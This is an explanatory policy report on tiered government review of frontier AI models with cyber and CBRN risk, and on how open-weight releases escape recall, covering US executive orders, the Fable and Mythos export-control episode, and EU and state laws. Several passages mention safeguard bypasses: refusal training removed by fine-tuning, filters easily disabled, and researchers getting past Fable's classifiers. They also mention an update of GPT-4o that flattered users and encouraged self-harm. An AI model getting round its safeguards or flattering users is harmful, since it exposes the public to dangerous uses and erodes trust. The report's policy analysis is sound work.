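# Extra review for AI models with biological, cyber or nuclear risks, and the release of open weights

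## Open weights, uplift and the idea of tiered review

Tiered scrutiny is a way of regulating artificial intelligence in which reviewers sort models by how much harm they could enable, and give the most dangerous class more testing, reporting or conditions on release. The harms are mostly cyberattacks and attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. AI companies already sort their own models this way, and governments have begun to. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

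Many governments that want this kind of review also support open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. It also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. Because the gap is this small, anyone designing a review of the most capable models has to decide what to do about the open ones.

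### From closed to downloadable

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples.

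People often call downloadable models "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code to themselves. A closed model's weights stay with the developer. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguished six levels of access, ranging from models that only the developer can use to models released with everything needed to rebuild them. The table below follows the later version by Bengio and colleagues.

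| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Interface with fine-tuning | Also customise the model through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
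| Weights, data and code | Also study how the developer trained it | BLOOM (BigScience) |

A developer can move a model down this table over time. Staged access means releasing the model to chosen users first, and to wider groups later or never. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese company Z.AI co-wrote, describes how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more users got access through an interface, and Z.AI released the weights only after safety evaluations were complete. Releasing in stages lets the developer see how people use the model while there is still time to change the safeguards or the plan.

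### What a developer gives up

With downloadable weights, a hospital can run a model without sending patient data to anyone, a small team can adapt it to a language that large companies ignore, and researchers can examine its inner workings. These advantages all depend on the developer not being in control. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor how the model is used, rely on the safeguards that a host runs around it, or recall it.

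Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use directly, because requests don't pass through its servers. With a closed model, the developer can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and ban accounts. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that many people who run open models rent computers from companies that specialise in hosting them. Those companies know which models they run, so a developer could still arrange some monitoring with them.

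Host-run safeguards are mostly filters that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. A developer can publish the filters along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes them as trivial for a user to disable. If the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the released weights keep that behavior, but users can weaken or remove it with further training.

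Of the controls a developer gives up by releasing weights, the ability to recall a model matters most for the design of a review. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back in this way. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which stops many casual users but does not remove the copies people have already made. As Tse and colleagues point out, a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, but cannot reverse an open release.

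Stealing a closed model's weights would have much the same effect as publishing them, but without any of the preparation for a release. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft.

### Uplift

Whether a model is dangerous depends on how much it helps someone who wants to do harm. This help is usually called uplift, the increase in a person's ability to carry out a task when they use the model.

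Suppose 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task alone and 15 in 100 complete it with a model. The absolute gain is 5 percentage points. The relative gain is 50%, since 15 is one and a half times 10. Both figures are correct, but they can give very different impressions. For example, a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is a relative gain of 100% and an absolute gain of 0.1 percentage points.

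The two measures can also rank groups of people in opposite orders. If a model raises the success rate of trained specialists from 80 in 100 to 88, their relative gain is only 10%, but their absolute gain of 8 points is larger than the novices' 5. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that states and similarly well-equipped groups may get less relative uplift because they start from a high level, but that a modest improvement could matter more in their hands because they have the staff, data and equipment to use it. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

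Small trials measure uplift badly. If 15 of 100 people with AI succeeded at a task and 10 of 100 without it did, that would be weak evidence of uplift, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 4 to plus 14 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points, a trial would need nearly 700 novices per group, a large number for a laboratory study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot that gave some participants an OpenAI model plus the internet and others the internet alone. The pilot had too few participants for statistically significant results.

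Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance, UK AISI reserves the term for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. The paper recommends that a claim of uplift specify the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison group and the period of study. Reviewers need these details to assess a claim that a model "provides uplift".

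### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Reviewers usually want to know what one particular release would change, so the comparison group deserves the most attention. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and other tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework around this idea in 2024 and found that most earlier studies of misuse had not clearly assessed marginal risk. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

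Agreement on the principle doesn't settle which baseline to use. In this example, which uses invented figures, 15 in 100 novices succeed at a task with a new model. The task and the model stay the same, and the only difference is what the comparison group has.

| What the comparison group has | Successes without the new model | Absolute gain from the new model | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 10 in 100 | 5 points | 50% |
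| The internet | 12 in 100 | 3 points | 25% |
| An existing open-weight model | 14 in 100 | 1 point | 7% |

Opponents of the release will quote the top row, and supporters will quote the bottom one. The bottom row is the most relevant to a decision about publishing one more model, because the existing open-weight model will stay available either way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, uses roughly this reasoning. It gives more weight than OpenAI gave in earlier releases to the change relative to existing technology, because so little can be done after release, and it compares gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking as well as with closed models.

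But that baseline changes with each release. If five releases in a row each add one point over the last, the number of novices who succeed rises from 10 in 100 to 15 in 100, though no single release looks important. Bengio and colleagues warn about this accumulation. Closed models are also an awkward baseline, because one that can do the task may still be of little use to an attacker if its host filters requests and bans accounts. An open-weight model that only matches the closed model's ability can therefore still add risk.

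A control group with internet access may now use AI too, because search engines include AI answers and participants can consult a chatbot after hours. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, therefore suggests that researchers may need to restrict what the control group can use. Otherwise a study could find little uplift partly because both groups had AI.

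Besides uplift, risk depends on how many people would attempt the attack, how much damage a successful attack would do and how well defences would hold.

### Why biology, chemistry, cyber and nuclear weapons

Models can help with many crimes, but reviewers single out these four areas because a single successful attack could kill large numbers of people or disable services a whole country relies on. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that nearly all of AI companies' published safety policies set triggers for extra precautions around offensive cyber abilities and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* adds that developers and government testing institutes now regard a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist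 attack as a credible concern. That list omits nuclear weapons, which may reflect differences in what each attack requires.

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large industrial facilities, and governments guard the stocks, so written advice does not remove the main obstacle, which is getting the material. Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are easier to make and far less destructive. Chemical weapons need precursor chemicals, many of which governments control, and some skill in handling them. The harm from a chemical weapon stays near the place of release.

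Biological weapons need much less material, because living agents multiply. The harder part is laboratory technique, much of which people learn by practice and seldom write down, so researchers run laboratory trials instead of relying on written questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting help from AI, and are still limited by their expertise and by the physical work. If an attacker did succeed with a contagious agent, it could spread from person to person for months, far beyond where it started.

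A cyber attack needs a computer and a connection. The work is mostly reading and writing code, which a model can do itself, so a model may carry out the attack as well as advise on it. Malicious software can spread around the world in hours. Defenders can also move quickly, by repairing the flaw or restoring systems from backups, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. Grouping the four risks together as "catastrophic misuse" hides these differences, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the others.

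### Three ways to sort models

A tiered scheme needs a rule for deciding which models get closer review. One rule uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold at 10^26. A developer knows this number roughly before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute thresholds for that reason, but concedes that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability.

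Fixed thresholds also become outdated in other ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier systems, the most capable of their day, doubles about every six months. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, and a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers many others. The same study notes that regulators rely on figures the developers report themselves. Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses while answering, which has become a major source of ability. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training compute is still useful as a first screen.

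Another rule assigns tiers by tested capability. Reviewers give the model dangerous tasks, or harmless stand-ins for them, and use the score to set the tier. The US order of June 2026 uses classified cyber tests in this way to determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Anthropic applied its own version when it held back its Mythos model from public release over cyber concerns. Testing measures dangerous capabilities directly, and it can catch a small model that compute thresholds miss, such as one made by distillation (training on the outputs of a larger model). However, it comes late in development, and a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full capabilities. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

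The remaining rule compares a model with other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. The leading open-weight models would probably fall within that year, judging by the cyber lag that UK AISI estimated. Tse and colleagues compare open-weight models with the closed frontier. They want the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for a release that exceeds it, standardised tests for one that matches it, and lighter measures for one well below it. A relative rule never goes out of date, but a model can drop out of the top tier because other models improved, even though its own dangerous abilities are unchanged.

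### The conflict

Review assumes that a decision can be revised. Publication cannot be undone.

People who accept both statements still disagree about what to do. Some would leave open-weight models out of the review schemes. Others would put open and closed models through the same test and use the result to decide whether the weights may be released. A third group would control access to models after publication. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

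## How the US government has reviewed dangerous models

Since 2023, the US executive branch has tried mandatory reporting, export controls, voluntary testing and pre-release review. None of these barred anyone from publishing weights.

| Date | Measure | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive order with a reporting duty for very large models | Same duty as closed models; publication stayed legal |
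| July 2024 | Commerce Department report on open weights | Advice to monitor them and not to restrict them yet |
| January 2025 | Export rule on chips and model weights | Exempt |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Encouraged |
| June 2026 | Executive order creating a voluntary review | No exemption, and no licence needed to publish |
| June 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Not affected; both models were closed |
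| August 2026 | Framework for carrying out the June order | Exempt, though officials talked of adding them |

### The 2023 order

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and strong performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

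The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to reach such performance. A model with the underlying ability counted even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Both rules suit open-weight models, because users can retrain them and remove the refusals.

There were no agreed tests for these abilities in 2023, so the order used training compute as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could write better criteria. The general threshold was 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, it was 10^23, because these models are usually far smaller than chatbots and the general threshold would have missed them. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size would take between 11 and 12 days at full capacity to reach 10^26 operations.

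Companies above the thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry. Companies only had to report, so a company whose tests went badly could still release the model and publish its weights.

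The open-weight models of the day were below the general threshold. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta put the training compute of its largest Llama 3.1 model at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold. That model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time. The biological threshold was easier to reach. The start-up EvolutionaryScale used about 10^24 operations, ten times that threshold, to train the largest version of its protein model ESM3, and published the weights of only a much smaller version.

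In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later Trump signed another order (reproduced by CounselStack) to remove other AI policies that he considered barriers to American innovation.

### The NTIA report

Biden's order put off the question of open weights by asking for a report on it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, delivered the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. It is probably still the US government's fullest explanation for not restricting open weights.

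The NTIA considered restricting the publication of weights, monitoring open models while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised against restrictions for the time being. It based this decision on marginal risk, the risk that open weights add when closed models and the internet could also help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The NTIA found little evidence of how large that added risk was. It had better evidence of the harms of restrictions. Open weights benefit privacy and research, help small companies, and reduce the market power of a few large firms. Restrictions on American developers also wouldn't apply to foreign ones, who could still publish weights and gain influence by doing so.

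The NTIA judged that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It therefore wanted the government to collect evidence on each risk, set thresholds in advance that would signal a need to change policy, and act if a model crossed them, possibly by restricting access to some weights.

Closed models served as an early warning in this plan. Open-weight models trail the closed frontier, so when a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, the government has some time before anyone can download a model with the same ability. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months for cyber abilities. Any early access the government gets before the closed model's release adds to that time. This is enough time to patch important software, but probably not enough to pass a law.

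The plan needed someone to do the monitoring and choose the thresholds. The NTIA didn't choose any thresholds, and six months later Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report.

### The export rule and the AI Action Plan

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration restricted the export of some closed model weights. The Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mainly limited how many advanced chips other countries could buy, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, because there is little point in restricting weights when anyone can download something better. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted the closed models it overtook.

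The department judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time, partly because the best open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones. This reason becomes weaker as the gap in capability narrows.

The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department under Trump announced plans to withdraw it. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026).

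Trump set out his own policy in July 2025 in the AI Action Plan, a long list of instructions to federal agencies. According to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), he also signed three executive orders on ideological bias in government AI, permits for data centres and exports of American AI technology. The plan supported open weights much more strongly than the NTIA, which had only tolerated them. It treated them as a strategic asset, on the theory that whichever models the world's businesses and universities build on may become global standards. Agencies were to make computing power easier for start-ups and academics to get, and to help small businesses adopt open models. The plan left developers to choose between open and closed release.

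Under the same plan, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for cyber and CBRN risks. Backing open weights is compatible with testing models as long as the tests find no dangerous abilities. The plan did not specify what should happen if CAISI found one in a model whose developer was about to publish the weights.

### CAISI's agreements and the arrival of Mythos

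CAISI cannot require developers to hand over a model and relies on voluntary agreements with them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. It described the new interest in testing as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

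All five companies keep their leading models closed, though all except Anthropic have published the weights of smaller or older ones. CAISI also tests Chinese open-weight models, beginning with DeepSeek's in September 2025, but it gets them only when they are released to the public, so it can warn users but is too late to affect the release.

The administration's change of attitude had a lot to do with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in spring 2026. The model could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. Anthropic held it back from the public and shared it with 50 organisations that used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. When Anthropic planned to add another 70, the White House objected, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models* (2026), a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It cited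 national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the extra users and the government at once. No formal review scheme existed yet, and Anthropic did not say whether it would contest the government's authority to object.

### The order of June 2

Trump called off a signing ceremony for the order planned for May 21 because he disliked the text. He told journalists he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. He signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony. PBS suggested that a review period longer than the order's 30 days might have looked too burdensome for such a competitive industry.

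The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests of cyber ability, with a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence and code-breaking service, decides which models qualify after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. Through the framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and choose with the government which "trusted partners" get it next.

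The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the public release may come later. A developer that used all 30 days and then spent a month with trusted partners would release the model publicly two months after first handing it over. This is mostly a commercial delay for a closed model, but for an open-weight model these are the last weeks in which anyone can change the decision to release it.

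The order does not mention open weights. Whether a model is covered depends only on its cyber ability, so an open-weight model that scored high enough would qualify. The order also rules out any mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, which protects people who publish weights as much as those who sell access. There is no technical obstacle to including open models, because the government can review a model before its weights are public. The staged release of GLM-5.3 worked roughly this way, with private security partners in place of the government.

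On paper, then, a developer can ignore the scheme. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasted it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Lawyers were less sure that developers would feel free to stay out. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) found no penalties for doing so, but warned that a company that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. They also saw some continuity with Biden, whose White House had collected voluntary promises of safety testing from AI companies in 2023. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" and pointed to the arrangements behind it, including the NSA's tests.

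The order also moved influence away from CAISI by giving the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing the scheme. While agencies were carrying out the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Those reports had been one of the few ways for outsiders to learn what government testers found.

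### Biology and nuclear weapons

Only cyber ability can make a model "covered". A model could be better than any other at helping people handle dangerous pathogens and still not be covered if its cyber score was low. This may not matter much for general-purpose models, since those best at science also tend to be good at code. It matters more for specialised biological models, which write no code. Biden's order had a separate threshold for them, but Trump's has nothing similar.

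The government tests models for these risks outside the order. CAISI covers biology and chemistry. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the centre its present name in June 2025, he listed biosecurity, chemical weapons and cybersecurity among its priorities. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, handles nuclear questions. Its staff can judge whether an answer about weapon design is dangerous, which people without access to classified information mostly can't. It has worked with Anthropic on testing models for nuclear risks since 2024. UK AISI also tests for biological and chemical risks, and developers do much of the testing themselves.

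All of this depends on developers' cooperation, as the cyber review does. But under the order, a worrying result in biology doesn't lead to a designation, a review period or a list of trusted partners. If CAISI found such a result, the developer would learn of it and decide what to do.

### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a different law to take two models offline.

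Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous cyber requests). Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the launch and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

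At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export either model anywhere, or to give any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. In his letter, Lutnick cited the broader fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. The administration also said that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

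Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), arguing that the technique was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known flaws. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the Amazon method had led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, many found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration. These included Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models.

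If those tests are right, the government shut down a closed model over something that people could already do with a downloadable one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. The government still had reason to worry, because only Fable's filters kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, and even a narrow bypass was evidence that the filters had holes. The bypass that Amazon found may have added almost no risk, but nobody knew how much the next one would add.

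The legal basis was weaker. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Others pointed out that Anthropic's customers use the model remotely, without receiving a copy, and that the export regulations do not control remote access. Before the letter's contents were public, Just Security's analysts guessed that Lutnick had used a different power under the same act, which lets the department privately notify a company that it needs a licence. They said such notices were not new, but called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic complied, so the episode did not settle whether Lutnick had the authority.

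Over the following weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of users. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

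Anthropic made concessions to get the controls lifted. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. It also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for later models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

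These events could be the result of a feud between Anthropic and the Trump administration, which would make them weaker evidence against calling government review "voluntary". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump responded in February by ordering federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the export controls as further punishment. Bove, citing Politico, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

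OpenAI also held back a model at the government's request, though it had no such public quarrel with the administration. On June 26, the day Mythos partly returned, it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI complied but called such reviews unsustainable, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite "optimal". The best reading is probably that the June order is voluntary but the government's wider relationship with closed developers is not. Developers know that officials can use other powers, and taking part in testing and receiving approval did not protect one company from them three days later.

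All of these powers worked because the models were closed. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours because every copy ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. If it had published the weights on June 9, Lutnick's letter three days later could have stopped Anthropic from hosting the model, but copies that others had already made would have kept working. Sobhan reported that European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to secure its own AI. Weights that European countries could run on their own computers would meet that goal.

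### The August framework

The June order's 60-day deadline was August 1. On August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day White House staff went through it with companies including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, and the White House indicated that it would not publish the text. Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

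According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". "National security risk" could include biology, but the underlying order still refers only to cyber tests. During the 30-day review, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because later training can change what a model can or will do.

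The framework exempts open models from the scheme and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The exemption did not come from the June order, which did not distinguish open models from others.

Officials have not explained the exemption publicly. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia and a prominent advocate of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, and that Nvidia staff attended the briefing. These contacts do not show that he got the clause written. A practical argument for the exemption is that a voluntary American scheme would never have reached the strongest open-weight developers, who are Chinese. A lobbyist quoted in Axios'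 *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Companies join to stay on good terms with the US government, and Chinese companies have little reason to care about that. Whether to limit Chinese models by other means is a separate dispute.

The argument about China explains why the framework would miss Kimi, but it doesn't justify exempting an American company that wants to publish weights. Under the reported definition, a company whose model is above the NSA's cyber threshold could avoid the review by publishing the weights, which nobody can reverse. That is an odd result for a scheme meant to catch dangerous models early, even if few companies would publish weights just to avoid a voluntary 30-day review, since they earn back the cost of training by selling access.

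Officials seem to have had doubts as well. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that, according to people familiar with the August 4 meeting, the administration might add open-weight models later. On August 12 an official told WIRED that these models would be included once they reached the frontier. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described this as a reversal, or at least a softening, of the position given to companies the week before.

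Whether the review covers open-weight models depends on what "the frontier" means there. If it means a fixed level of ability, such as the NSA's threshold, open-weight models will reach it some months after the first closed ones. If it means keeping pace with the best closed models, open-weight models may never qualify. Mythos Preview appeared in spring 2026. An open-weight model that matched it four to seven months later would have the abilities that alarmed the White House, but under the second definition it would fall outside the review because newer closed models would still be ahead of it.

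Nobody outside the briefings can check which meaning officials intend. Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing. Critics from both parties objected. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none "to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the text. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one critic who called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". It also quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to regulate frontier AI and wants a civilian agency in charge.

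The secrecy is hardest on developers who were not at the meeting. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers are exempt for now, but if officials extended the review to open models, they would have to prepare for rules that their largest competitors had already read. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House that month to publish it.

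## Tiers written into law and bills

The August framework is secret, and a later president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order. Laws have public texts and are harder to undo. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models. Members of Congress have proposed several more, but none had become law by early December 2026.

Most of these texts treat publishing weights as one way of releasing a model, so the duties before release are the same for open and closed models. The duties after release are written for developers that still control the model, and developers lose that control when they publish the weights.

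| Scheme | Trigger for the top tier | Main duties | Who decides on release | If the weights are open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the weights | Developer; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The open-source exemption lapses |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, audits, ability to shut down | Developer, with a ban on unreasonable risk | Shutdown only for copies the developer controls |
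| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Developer | Same duties; security only for unreleased weights |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Developer | Same duties |
| Senate framework of 2024 (never enacted) | More than 10^26 operations, plus broad or sensitive uses | Safeguards against four risks, federal licence | Federal reviewer | Licence for open release only at low risk |
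| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | More than 10^26 operations, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Safety framework, audit, outside verification | Developer; Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency | Publishing weights can require a new risk assessment |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced models | Independent evaluation, approval before release | New Commerce regulator | No separate rule reported |
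| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Government testing, safety standards, liability | Developer; the Commerce Secretary can block release | No separate rule reported |
| Chinese safety framework (guidance) | Graded by use, ability and scale | Voluntary precautions | Developer | Warnings, but no limit on publication |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. All providers must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce risks that could spread across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

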